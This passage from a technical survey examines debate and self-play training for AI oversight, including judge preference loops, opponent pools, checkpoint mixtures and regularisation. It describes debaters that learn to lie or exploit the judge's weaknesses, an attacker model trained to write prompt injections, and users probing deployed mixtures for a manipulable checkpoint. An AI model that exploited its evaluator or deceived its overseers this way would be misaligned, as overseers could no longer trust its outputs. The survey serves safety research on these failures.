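*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the most negative result. Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train language models to play prover–estimator debate, in which an estimator assesses a prover's claims. The tasks required reasoning over long texts and had checkable answers. Although they designed the rewards to match the theory, debate consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. The agents converged either to degenerate strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or to equilibria where their exchanges carried no information.

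This is failure by convergence, at least as Guan and Hou describe it. The uninformative equilibria resemble the prover–verifier game in which the verifier ignores the prover, so neither side has a reason to change. The exploits are harder to classify because, if the estimator is still learning, each one lasts only until the estimator corrects the weakness. In a longer run, the agents might then move on to another exploit and later return to the first. Matching late provers against early estimators, and early provers against late ones, would test for this.

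They conclude more broadly that gradient training may be unable to find an equilibrium that rewards honesty, even when one exists. Lechner and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in theory, and their result doesn't involve cycling either.

### How often judges' preferences form loops

The clearest measurements of loops in judges' preferences come from ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, took three models' answers to the same instruction and had a judge compare each pair. Because judges often favour an answer for its position, Xu and colleagues presented each pair twice in each order and averaged the results.

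The table gives the share of instructions on which each judge's preferences formed a loop.

| Quality of the three models | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| One well ahead, the other two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Two close, the third well behind | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

A judge that tossed a fair coin for each comparison would produce a loop 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are loops. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rates are only slightly lower. On more than 96% of instructions, changing the order of the answers changed at least one of its three verdicts. Its loops therefore seem to come mostly from an inability to distinguish better answers from worse ones.

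GPT-4 Turbo was much more consistent, but its judgements formed loops most often when the three models were similar in quality. This is a risk for self-play, where the opponents are often neighbouring checkpoints of one model. Both judges date from 2023, and newer ones may be more consistent.

Changing the prompt helped little. Giving the judge a checklist slightly reduced the number of loops. Asking it to reason step by step made it less sensitive to the order of the answers but led to more loops. Allowing ties also led to more loops. *ELSPR* (2025) instead proposes representing each set of comparisons as a tournament graph to identify inconsistent preferences, then removing them from the data used to train judges.

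### Noise and stable loops

A loop in one set of verdicts does not show that a judge's underlying preferences form a loop. Suppose a judge prefers A to B 60% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and, as Elo ratings would predict, A to C 69% of the time. These preferences are consistent, but if the judge compares each pair once, the three verdicts form a loop about 22% of the time. If it compares each pair 101 times and the majority decides, loops appear less than 0.1% of the time.

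Training depends on win rates over many debates, so this kind of noise slows learning but does not make debaters cycle through strategies. A stable loop does make them cycle, for example when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 60% of repeated comparisons.

Xu and colleagues found some evidence of stable loops. Even on instructions where GPT-4 Turbo picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs, some of its verdicts formed loops, so a preference for one position cannot explain every loop. They suggest that the judge may weigh different criteria when the answers are close in quality. For example, it might choose A over B for accuracy, B over C for clarity and C over A for detail.

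### From answers to debate strategies

A debater uses its strategy on many questions, so its payoff depends on the average verdict. Xu and colleagues also averaged the verdicts for 20 models over all the instructions. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, they found no loop among the 1,140 possible groups of three models, but they found smaller inconsistencies. One version of GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. Elo ratings would therefore predict that this version of GPT-4 Turbo also wins 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

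Loops on individual questions can run in different directions and cancel out, which may be one reason so few survive averaging. But averaging can also create a loop. Suppose debaters can quote the source, reason step by step or attack the opponent, and the judge ranks these strategies consistently on each of three equally common types of question:

- On the first type, quoting beats reasoning and reasoning beats attacking.
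- On the second, reasoning beats attacking and attacking beats quoting.
- On the third, attacking beats quoting and quoting beats reasoning.

Over all questions, quoting beats reasoning, reasoning beats attacking, and attacking beats quoting, each two thirds of the time. A debater that uses the same strategy on every question could therefore cycle through the three, but one that can recognise the type of question could use the best strategy for each type and would have no reason to change.

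The absence of loops among 20 chatbots is only modest evidence about trained debaters, because nobody had trained those chatbots to persuade this judge or to beat each other in front of it. In Go, ordinary strong programs also formed a fairly clear ranking until Wang and colleagues trained an attacker against KataGo. Debate training is closer to how that attacker was trained, since it searches for whatever beats the current opponent.

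When the two sides have different jobs, their strategies can cycle even without a loop among answers. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned both to point out skipped steps and to complain about ambiguous wording. In a made-up example, a short solution wins 80% of the time against complaints about wording but only 50% against complaints about skipped steps, and the reverse holds for a long solution. The critic would complain about skipped steps when solutions are short, the solver would write longer ones, the critic would switch to complaints about wording, and the solver would return to short solutions. Such a cycle would change the debaters' style without necessarily affecting their honesty. In the actual run, though, complaints about wording rarely won a majority of the judge's votes.

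### Loops in human preferences

Human judges may form loops too. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, cite psychological research going back to 1969 that found loops in people's choices, and they build a preference model that allows for them. Standard models give each answer a single score r, which rules out loops. Their model also gives each answer a list of numbers v, and the log odds that answer i beats answer j are

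r_i − r_j + v_iᵀWv_j.

The matrix W makes the last term change sign when i and j are swapped. The model therefore splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part, the same split Balduzzi and colleagues used for game-playing agents. In the simplest version, each v is a point on a circle, and the last term is the sine of the angle between the two points. Three answers with equal scores, spaced evenly around the circle, each beat the next about 70% of the time. The sine is at most 1, so an answer whose score is more than 1 above the others beats them all, even if the others form a loop.

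When built on one small language model, the new preference model improved accuracy on a standard benchmark by 1.23%. This gain doesn't measure how often people's preferences form loops, because it may come from other features of the model, which also did better on questions where several answers are equally good.

To measure how often people's preferences form a loop, researchers would need the same person to compare each pair in a group of three answers, preferably more than once. Many preference datasets contain only one comparison per prompt, so researchers cannot use them to check for loops.

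Pooling the verdicts of several judges can also create loops. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites theoretical work suggesting that a diverse jury could reduce the risk that one judge's systematic errors let a dishonest debater win. But if three jurors rank the three strategies above in the three different orders, a majority vote produces the same loop, even though each juror is consistent. Designers who replace a single judge with a jury would therefore have to test the jury's combined verdicts for loops.

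## Training against past opponents and averaging over checkpoints

Developers can use old checkpoints to counter cycling in two ways. They can keep the checkpoints as opponents, so the learner still trains against strategies its current opponent has dropped. They can also deploy a mixture of checkpoints instead of the last one, because in a zero-sum game the average strategy of low-regret learners approaches equilibrium even if their latest strategies never settle.

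### Opponent pools

*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) uses a simple version of the pool. Before each match, the program selects the latest checkpoint as the opponent with probability p and otherwise picks an earlier one at random. The opponent's weights stay frozen during the match, so the learner faces an ordinary single-player problem. The mix of opponents changes only when a new checkpoint joins the pool.

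Designers have to decide how old the opponents in the pool should be. The simulated badminton players in *ShuttleArena* (2026) first trained mainly against recent checkpoints, and their progress tended to level off around 3 million steps. The designers suspected the players had overfitted to a narrow style, so they drew most later opponents from older checkpoints. They also kept a small share of hand-written opponents throughout.

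A pool of past opponents can also slow learning. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compared training against current and past versions of an agent in a card game with hidden hands. With two learning algorithms, agents that always played against their current version had evaluation win rates 1 to 6 percentage points higher than agents that played against past checkpoints. The paper's explanation is that old opponents are more varied but put less pressure on the learner to improve. These win rates measure overall strength but don't show whether the agents forgot how to beat old strategies.

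Training against a pool of past opponents does not by itself guarantee convergence. Fictitious play has a convergence guarantee, but it requires each player to find a best response to the opponent's whole history. A network trained against a pool instead takes small steps against whichever opponents it draws.

### Neural fictitious self-play

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) adapts fictitious play to neural networks. Each player has two networks. The first uses reinforcement learning to approximate a best response to the other players. The second learns to imitate everything the first has done so far, so it approximates the player's average strategy.

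At the start of each game, the player chooses its best-response network with probability 0.1 and its average network otherwise. Opponents therefore mostly face its average strategy, which changes slowly. The player stores its actions for imitation only in games where it uses the best response.

The imitation memory must represent the whole run, so it is filled by reservoir sampling. After N actions, a memory with room for M of them holds each one with probability M/N, however old it is. When Heinrich and Silver replaced the reservoir with a window of recent actions, training diverged.

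In Leduc poker, a game with six cards, the average strategy reached an exploitability of 0.06. An exact version of fictitious play needs about 1,000 iterations to do as well. Heinrich and Silver also trained a standard reinforcement learner and fitted a network to its average behaviour without letting that network play. This average did not approach equilibrium. They attribute the failure to the learner's experience, which covered a narrow and fast-changing set of situations. Averaging a run afterwards may therefore not be enough if the learners did not have low regret during the run.

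The method relies on the convergence guarantee of fictitious play in two-player zero-sum games. That guarantee allows approximate best responses, but it does not establish that a trained network's responses will be good enough. The method adds modest overhead, since it requires a second network and a large memory of past actions but no stored old checkpoints.

### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, keep the old policies themselves. Their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), repeats four steps:

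1. Play every stored policy of one side against every stored policy of the other and record the average results in a payoff table.
2. Use the table to choose a mixture of stored policies for each side.
3. Train a new policy for each side against opponents drawn from the other side's mixture.
4. Add the new policies to the store.

The rule in step 2 determines which algorithm PSRO becomes. If the mixture gives equal weight to every stored policy, PSRO is a form of fictitious play. If the mixture is an equilibrium of the payoff table, PSRO becomes an older algorithm called double oracle. If all the weight goes on the latest frozen policy, it becomes iterated best response. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) used the last rule to train a language model for a repeated game between a seeker and a hider, with three iterations, each against the model's preceding version. In rock–paper–scissors, iterated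 best response goes from rock to paper to scissors and returns to rock in the third iteration. Three iterations could therefore reveal a cycle of at most three strategies.

The equilibrium rule stops after three policies. Since the game is symmetric, both sides can share one store.

| Stored policies | Equilibrium of the table | Best response | Its payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
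| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | No move is better | 0 |

The mixture is as exploitable with two policies as with one, but adding a third makes it unexploitable. A developer who stopped after the second round would have seen no sign that the solution was close.

Double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in a finite two-player game because each round must add a policy that was missing, but it may have to add nearly all of them. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which both players name a number and the player with the higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. The best response to 7 is therefore 8, although the only equilibrium is for both players to name the largest number allowed. With numbers written as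 20 binary digits, there are about a million choices, and a run that starts in the lower half needs more than 500,000 rounds. Zhang and Sandholm write that, in practice, tens or hundreds of rounds have been enough for strong play even in very large games.

The equilibrium rule also has a weakness that matters for debate. Lanctot and colleagues warn that a policy trained against an equilibrium mixture may not cope with situations the mixture never produces. Suppose that, in the earlier game, the store holds a liar and a truthful debater who can rebut lies. The equilibrium puts all its weight on the truthful debater, so the next debater meets no lies in training and may be unable to rebut them.

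The payoff table limits the damage. It records that the new debater loses to the liar, so no equilibrium gives the new debater more weight than the one that beats the liar. Lying therefore gains nothing against the mixture, although it would beat the new debater alone. Lanctot and colleagues address the problem by giving every stored policy a minimum share of the training games. If 20% of games were reserved for this and split evenly among 20 stored policies, the liar would appear in at least 1% of games.

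### Debate as a repeated game

Both methods rely on a trained network to find good responses. Chen, Chen and colleagues study what this ability would guarantee in debate in *AI safety by debate via regret minimization* (2023). They treat debate as a game that the same players repeat for many independent rounds. Payoffs are between 0 and 1 and need not be zero-sum. Each strategy is a whole text. With a vocabulary of 200,000 words and texts of up to 100 words, there are roughly 2¹⁷⁰⁰ strategies, so no algorithm can consider them one by one. An efficient algorithm may use time and memory that grow polynomially with the length of a text, but not with the number of possible texts.

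An unaided human cannot keep regret low within those limits. Chen and colleagues model an AI as an "optimisation oracle", which takes the opponent's past moves and returns the strategy that would have done best against them. Earlier work shows that this oracle is still not enough for an efficient algorithm with low regret. A "smooth" oracle, which adds random noise before computing the best strategy, makes one possible.

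That earlier result concerns ordinary (external) regret, which compares a player's record with that of the best single strategy. Chen and colleagues extend it to internal regret, which measures how much the player would have gained by replacing one strategy with another every time it played the first. Their algorithm requires a smooth oracle that can search over such replacements. If both players use the algorithm, the record of their joint play approaches a correlated equilibrium, where a mediator draws a pair of strategies and tells each player only its own, and neither gains by playing something else.

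Internal regret can detect a problem that external regret, the earlier diagnostic, does not. In the prover–verifier game with two solution formats, a prover that lied in every round and switched formats in step with the verifier had no external regret, but it did have internal regret. If it had replaced its dishonest solutions in one format with honest ones in the same format, it would have gained 1/3 in each of half the rounds, an average of 1/6 per round.

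The theorem concerns the record of play, so the debaters' latest strategies may still cycle. Chen and colleagues use Gumbel noise in their proof. An oracle that adds this noise to each strategy's total score picks strategies with the same probabilities as multiplicative weights, the rule that cycles in rock–paper–scissors. Debaters can also lie in a correlated equilibrium if the judge rewards lies. Chen and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the more truthful player will win most rounds.

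The algorithm is efficient only in the theoretical sense. The main term in its bound on total regret over T rounds can be as low as 4√(T ln N), where N is the number of strategies. With 2¹⁷⁰⁰ strategies, that term guarantees an average regret below 0.1 only after about 2 million rounds. Each round needs roughly T calls to the oracle, for a total of around 4 trillion calls. Actual learners may do far better than the theorem guarantees.

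### Mixtures, distillation and averaged weights

Practitioners use "averaging" for three operations. The theorem about average policies covers one of them, mixing policies, in which a system draws one checkpoint at random and uses it for a whole conversation. Poker researchers have done this with small networks. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2019) draws one stored network at the start of each game and keeps it until the end, and *DREAM* (2020) notes that this is mathematically equivalent to playing the average policy.

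Drawing a new checkpoint for every speech would produce different behavior from the average policy. Suppose the mixture contains an honest and a dishonest debater in equal parts. The honest one opens with a quotation in 80% of debates, and the dishonest one does so in 20%. After an opening quotation, the average policy continues like the honest debater 80% of the time. If a new checkpoint were drawn, the debate would continue that way only 50% of the time, and the new checkpoint might defend a lie that the previous speech had refuted.

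Distillation trains one network to imitate the mixture, as the average network does in neural fictitious self-play. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) does the same at the end of training on poker. The network learns the right continuation after each opening if its training data contain whole games in the right proportions. Distillation needs only one set of weights, but imitation errors can make the network more exploitable than the mixture. Arnesen and colleagues first trained their debaters to imitate transcripts from humans and GPT-4, which shows that language models can learn from a mixture of debaters, but not that they would reproduce its proportions accurately enough to keep exploitability low.

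Averaging the weights of checkpoints takes even fewer computing resources, but the theorem does not cover it, and the averaged network can be more or less honest than an equal mixture of the checkpoints. For example, a network with a single weight w might lie with probability σ(w), where σ is the logistic function. Checkpoints with weights of −6 and 2 lie 0.2% and 88% of the time, so their mixture lies 44% of the time, but the network with the averaged weight of −2 lies only 12% of the time. With weights of −2 and 6, the mixture lies 56% of the time and the averaged network 88%.

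Weight averages nevertheless have the most direct use in language models. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a method that trains a model against an opponent whose weights are an average of the model's past weights, but warns that this opponent is not guaranteed to behave like a mixture of past policies. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a running average of weights as a slowly changing target for training. Both methods use the average to guide training, whereas the GAN experiments used it to replace the latest weights.

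### Populations of language models

The best examples of populations of language models come from red-teaming, in which one model searches for inputs that make another misbehave. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) trained several attackers against a defending side. It combined the attackers using an equilibrium solver and fictitious play, much as PSRO does, and added a measure of how varied their attacks were.

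In the largest such run, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker to write prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as an email. In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With many defenders with different weaknesses, it learned to probe each one. When it had trained against nine frozen defenders, the attacks that worked on one often failed on the others. The final attacker trained against a suite of past models up to GPT-5.5, using about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of a recent production model.

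Wallace and colleagues also matched attacker checkpoints against earlier and later defender checkpoints from self-play, a cross-play test that most language-model studies omit. Later attackers did better against nearly all the defenders, and early attackers did poorly. In this test, at least, the attacker did not lose the ability to beat old defenders. This does not show that a population was responsible, because Wallace and colleagues do not report the same test with and without one. During training, the attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to resist its current strategy, then recovered when the attacker found another. The cross-play results suggest that the attacker was improving, although a plot of its success rate during training could look like a cycle.

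This is encouraging for self-play between language models, but a program can often check whether a prompt injection worked. In debate, the judge decides who wins, so a population of debaters may become more varied in how it exploits the judge.

Populations of debaters are rarer. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) evolves prompts that serve as debate strategies and ranks them by Elo rating, with each debater assigned a side. Several of the prompts it lists instruct the debater to present itself as the leading authority or expert on the topic. A pool full of such prompts would have little variety, even with many opponents. No published run appears to have trained a population of debaters that choose their own answers and tracked the population's honesty rate.

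### What a mixture does for honesty

A mixture's honesty rate is the average of its members' rates. If the honesty rate swings evenly between 95% and 50% during a run, a mixture of all the checkpoints is honest about 73% of the time. This rate no longer depends on when training stopped, so it is easier to test and predict. But the last checkpoint might have been more honest than the mixture, and in some conversations users still get answers from checkpoints that are honest only half the time.

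In the earlier game where the judge's verdicts form a loop, PSRO with the equilibrium rule would start with truth, add lie B and then lie A, and stop at the equilibrium mixture, in which truth has a probability of only 25%.

If truth beats every lie, the average approaches honesty, but an equal-weight average does so slowly because early checkpoints continue to count as much as later ones. A debater that lied throughout the first 10% of training and never again would still lie in 10% of the mixture's conversations. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* weights each checkpoint in proportion to its position in the run, which would cut that figure to about 1%. However, favoring recent checkpoints can make the mixture less stable, because a mixture that mostly reflects the latest part of a long cycle will change as the cycle continues.

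Developers could instead give more weight to the checkpoints they find most honest. But they cannot reliably measure honesty on questions without known answers, and the theorem's protection against exploitation would no longer apply to the reweighted mixture.

### What a pool does for honesty

Training against a pool of past opponents affects what the final checkpoint has learned, so it can do more than average over past behaviour. It can keep the learner from forgetting how to refute lies, provided the learner encounters enough of them.

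The lying-and-checking game shows how many lies this takes. Suppose that checking is free, that the checker learns by multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.1, and that it forgets 1% of its check rate at each update, as before. If a share ℓ of the claims it sees are lies, learning raises the check rate c by about 0.1ℓc(1 − c) per update and forgetting lowers it by 0.01c. The two balance at

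c = 1 − 0.1/ℓ.

When half of the practice claims are lies, the check rate stays at 80%. Lying stops being advantageous at a check rate of 20%, and the rate stays above that only if more than 12.5% of the claims are lies.

A pool can drop below that share without anyone noticing. Suppose the ten oldest checkpoints always lie, all later ones are honest, and half of the training games use the latest checkpoint. Once the pool contains more than 40 earlier checkpoints, lies appear in less than 12.5% of training games. The check rate then falls towards a level where lying is worthwhile again. New liars would eventually join the pool and raise the share, creating a slow cycle. Designers can avoid this by reserving a fixed share of games for known liars, or by choosing opponents according to how often they win, as AlphaStar's league did.

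Frozen liars also help against rotation, where checking takes effort. In the earlier version of the game, each check lowers the checker's payoff by 0.2, and the prover lies 20% of the time at equilibrium. If 10% of the checker's opponents are frozen liars, the current prover has to lie only about 11% of the time to bring the total to 20%. If more than 20% are frozen liars, the checker does best to always check, and the current prover does best to be honest. The pool achieves this by changing the game so that the checker trains against more lies than it will meet later, and the checker spends effort on many unnecessary checks.

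The pool should include honest opponents as well as dishonest ones. In Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues had the attacker rewrite harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because a defender that saw only harmful requests could win by refusing everything. A critic trained only against dishonest opponents could likewise learn to object to every claim.

### Storing, serving and testing a population

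For language models, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) describe the cost of keeping past policies as "prohibitively high" in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*. This seems too pessimistic for storage. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 100 full checkpoints need 1.4 terabytes. If training changes only an adapter, a small set of added weights, and each adapter is a hundredth of the model's size, 100 adapters need only 14 gigabytes. Serving many checkpoints need not multiply the computation either, since each conversation uses only one, although the provider has to keep many of them ready.

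It is harder to reduce the compute needed for testing. A payoff table for 100 debaters has 4,950 pairings. At 100 debates per pairing, the table takes 495,000 debates, and each new debater adds another 10,000. Even then, the standard error of each win rate can be as high as five percentage points. Lanctot and colleagues describe a parallel version of PSRO that avoids the table by estimating the mixtures during play, but the developer then loses a direct record of which old strategies still work.

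A deployed mixture also creates a security problem. Its low exploitability depends on an opponent not knowing which member it faces, but a user can start new conversations until a weak member appears. If one checkpoint in 20 accepts a certain manipulation, 14 attempts give a better than even chance of reaching it. A developer would have to test each member separately, since an average over the mixture could hide the one that fails.

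## Methods meant to make the final checkpoint converge

Opponent pools and mixtures are meant to work even if the latest strategy keeps changing. Other methods change the learning rule so that the latest strategy converges, which would leave the developer with one ordinary model to test and deploy. In several board and card games, these methods have done at least as well as populations. Many of them, however, converge to the equilibrium of a slightly different game.

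### Looking one step ahead

In the game of xy, plain gradient steps spiral outwards because each player responds to where its opponent is now and ignores where it is going. The extragradient method corrects for this with a trial step. From the point (x, y), the players first compute

x̂ = x − ηy and ŷ = y + ηx.

They then return to (x, y) and take their real step using the slopes at the trial point:

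x′ = x − ηŷ = (1 − η²)x − ηy and y′ = y + ηx̂ = (1 − η²)y + ηx.

Squaring and adding shows that each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by

(1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴,

which is below 1 for any η between 0 and 1. With η = 0.1, the players are about 0.61 times as far from the equilibrium after 100 steps as at the start, whereas plain steps would leave them 1.64 times as far away.

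Each extragradient update needs two sets of gradients, so in debate it would roughly double the number of debates to generate. The optimistic method needs only one. It replaces the opponent's current number y with 2y − y_previous, which assumes that y will change by the same amount again. With η = 0.1, it also eventually shrinks the squared distance by about 1% per step.

### Adding a penalty

Another option is to penalise both players for large numbers. If the minimiser pays an extra λx²/2 and the maximiser an extra λy²/2, simultaneous gradient steps multiply the squared distance by

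(1 − ηλ)² + η².

This is below 1 only if η is below 2λ/(1 + λ²), so the penalty has to be strong enough for the step size. With η = 0.1, the players still spiral outwards at λ = 0.02, where the limit on η is about 0.04, but they converge at λ = 0.1, where the limit is about 0.2. If only one player has a penalty, as when a designer regularises the prover but not the verifier, the condition becomes η < λ, so the penalty has to be about twice as strong.

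With λ = η, the penalty shrinks the distance to the equilibrium exactly as fast as the extragradient method does. Unlike the extragradient method, though, the penalty can change where the players settle. It doesn't here because it pulls towards zero, which happens to be the equilibrium. If it pulled x towards 1 instead, with λ = 0.1, the players would settle at about x = 0.01 and y = 0.10.

The penalty has an advantage over the extragradient method when gradients are noisy, as they are when a judge's verdicts are the only feedback. Suppose each player's measured gradient has an independent random error with standard deviation s. Under the extragradient method, the players' typical distance from the equilibrium levels off at about 1.4s. Smaller steps do not reduce this distance, because they weaken the pull towards the equilibrium as much as they weaken the noise. With a penalty of λ = 0.1,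 the typical distance from the resting point is about 0.3s at step size η = 0.01 and 0.1s at η = 0.001.

### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to games with moves and probabilities. Their method, magnetic mirror descent, pulls each player towards a fixed reference policy μ, which they call the magnet. If v_a is the average payoff of move a, the new policy π is the one that maximises

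(average payoff of π) − α·KL(π, μ) − (1/η)·KL(π, current policy).

Here KL(π, μ), the sum of π_a log(π_a/μ_a) over all moves, measures how far π is from μ. The number α sets the strength of the pull, and η limits the size of the step. The solution is

new π_a ∝ [π_a · μ_a^(αη) · exp(ηv_a)]^(1/(1 + αη)).

With α = 0, this is multiplicative weights, which cycles in rock–paper–scissors. Sokota and colleagues prove that with a positive α, the latest policies converge if η is at most α/L², where L is the largest payoff in the table (1 in rock–paper–scissors). With α = η = 0.1, the KL distance to the resting point falls by at least 1% per round and reaches a hundredth of its initial value within about 460 rounds. With α = η = 0.01, the bound for the same reduction is about 46,000 rounds.

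The policies settle at an equilibrium of the penalised game, where neither player can gain by changing policy alone once the penalty is included. If μ is uniform, the penalty rewards randomness, and the result is a "quantal response equilibrium", in which better moves are more likely but every move keeps some probability. To get closer to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, Sokota and colleagues either reduced α during training or let the reference trail behind the current policy. On small poker and dice games, the latest policies then did about as well as the average policies from a standard poker-solving method. But *NashDreamer* (2026) reports that no convergence proof is known for magnetic mirror descent with a shrinking penalty or a moving reference.

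### DeepNash and Stratego

DeepMind's program DeepNash uses a moving reference that does come with a proof, at least for small games. It plays Stratego, in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe its learning rule, regularised Nash dynamics, which repeats three steps:

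1. Charge each player for straying from its reference policy, and pay the same amount to its opponent, so that the game stays zero-sum.
2. Let the players learn until they settle.
3. Make the policies they have settled on the new references.

They illustrate the rule with matching pennies. Both players start with a reference strategy that plays heads 99.9% of the time, and α is 0.2. In the first round, the matcher settles at 89.6% heads and the mismatcher at 26.3%. Continuing the calculation gives about 47% and 39% after the second round, and 48% and 50% after the third. Each round ends at the equilibrium of a modified game, but the errors shrink, and the sequence converges to a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

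DeepNash approximates these steps with a neural network and uses no search. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong human players on an online platform and reached third place in the rankings. Perolat and colleagues write that training against past versions, as in StarCraft and Dota, is a helpful trick but lacks theoretical foundations. Their own network gave every move some probability and so made occasional blunders, which they reduced by removing very unlikely moves, a step that was also outside the theory.

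*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later Stratego program, Ataraxos, beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated human player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss, after training that cost a few thousand dollars. Training began with strong regularisation and large updates and reduced both together. The researchers explain that keeping the two in proportion damps the cycling that hidden information would otherwise cause. This is the same condition as in the xy game, applied on a much larger scale. Niemeijer had 20 games to look for weaknesses in a program that did not adapt to him, but the result does not rule out exploitable weaknesses. KataGo's record against humans was just as convincing before Wang and colleagues trained an attacker against it.

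### Do games need populations?

*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test. It introduces software that computes exact exploitability in five games with millions of possible situations, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. It compares seven algorithms in about 7,000 runs. Neural fictitious self-play, PSRO and the rule behind DeepNash did not outperform magnetic mirror descent and two ordinary policy-gradient methods trained by self-play. One of the ordinary methods was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for training game players and language models.

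The ordinary methods worked because of their entropy bonus, which experimenters often set near zero. This optional term in PPO rewards randomness and amounts to a KL penalty towards a uniform policy. The best coefficients in these games were between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries use defaults between 0 and 0.01. Special algorithms had seemed necessary partly because PPO was not tuned this way. In the earlier experiments of Sokota and colleagues, PPO with default settings did not reliably become less exploitable with training.

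Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of their five games are similar, that they tested only the original versions of fictitious self-play and PSRO, and that every run stopped after 10 million steps. Other comparisons also depend on tuning. *GARIP* (2026) uses a running average of past policies as its reference. With default settings, its exploitability in a three-card poker game was 0.076, compared with 0.30 for the DeepNash rule and 0.54 for magnetic mirror descent. The methods tied when each used its best settings.

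Plain policy-gradient self-play has also worked in a large game. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used it to train an agent for a strategy game with hidden information. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Training needed no opponent pool, but a running average of the weights consistently played better than the latest weights.

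These results weaken the case for populations as a remedy for rotation. They provide less evidence about forgetting, because final exploitability does not show which skills the agents gained and lost during training.

### Preference games for language models

Language models already train in a game of this kind in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, where two models answer the same prompt and a preference model estimates how likely a person is to prefer one answer to the other. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), researchers turned to this game because it allows for loops in people's preferences. The setting resembles debate without the arguments because two copies of a model compete for the approval of a fixed judge.

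Each player's objective also includes a KL penalty for moving away from the initial model. As *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains, this penalty gives the game a unique equilibrium, even if the preferences form a loop. The algorithm in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* blends the current policy with the initial model at each step and then improves the blend against itself. After t steps, the KL distance from the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(t + 1)), where τ is the strength of the penalty. This bound falls below 0.01 after about 80,000 steps with τ = 0.1 and about 8 million steps with τ = 0.01.

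Later methods improve on this guarantee. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) uses the trial step described above, and its distance from equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor with each update. The proof assumes that the model stores each answer's probability as a separate number, which no language model does. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* covers more general models. It shows that simple self-play converges if the regularisation is strong enough, and removes that condition by solving a series of games with an extra pull towards a recent policy.

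The KL penalty that Arnesen, Kirchner and their colleagues used in their oversight games is a regulariser of the same type. It may have helped keep those runs steady, along with the restarts and the replay. An experimenter could test this by reducing the penalty until a run begins to cycle. For a given penalty, smaller steps can also turn an outward spiral into an inward one, which may be one reason a lower learning rate stabilises two-player training.

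### What the pull does to honesty

A KL penalty changes what the debaters converge to as well as whether they converge. At the equilibrium of the penalised game, the probability of each strategy is proportional to

(its probability under the reference model) × exp(its average payoff/α).

The table gives the honesty rate at the penalised equilibrium, calculated with this formula for a reference model that tells the truth 80% of the time and splits the rest evenly among the available lies. A win again scores 1 and a loss −1.

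| Judge | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth beats the only lie in 70% of debates | 100% | 99.5% | 86% |
| Truth beats the only lie in 51% of debates | 97% | 83% | 80% |
| The only lie beats truth in 60% of debates | 0% | 35% | 77% |
| Verdicts form the earlier loop with lies A and B | 26% | 56% | 81% |

When the penalty for moving away from the starting model is strong, all four judges produce roughly the starting model's level of honesty, and their verdicts decide the outcome only when the penalty is weak. A run that stays about 80% honest under a strong penalty is therefore poor evidence that debate rewards honesty, since a judge that prefers lies would produce much the same result. The penalty also works against honesty when the starting model is mostly dishonest. If the starting model told the truth only 20% of the time, the judge in the first row would raise that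 to just 27% at α = 1.

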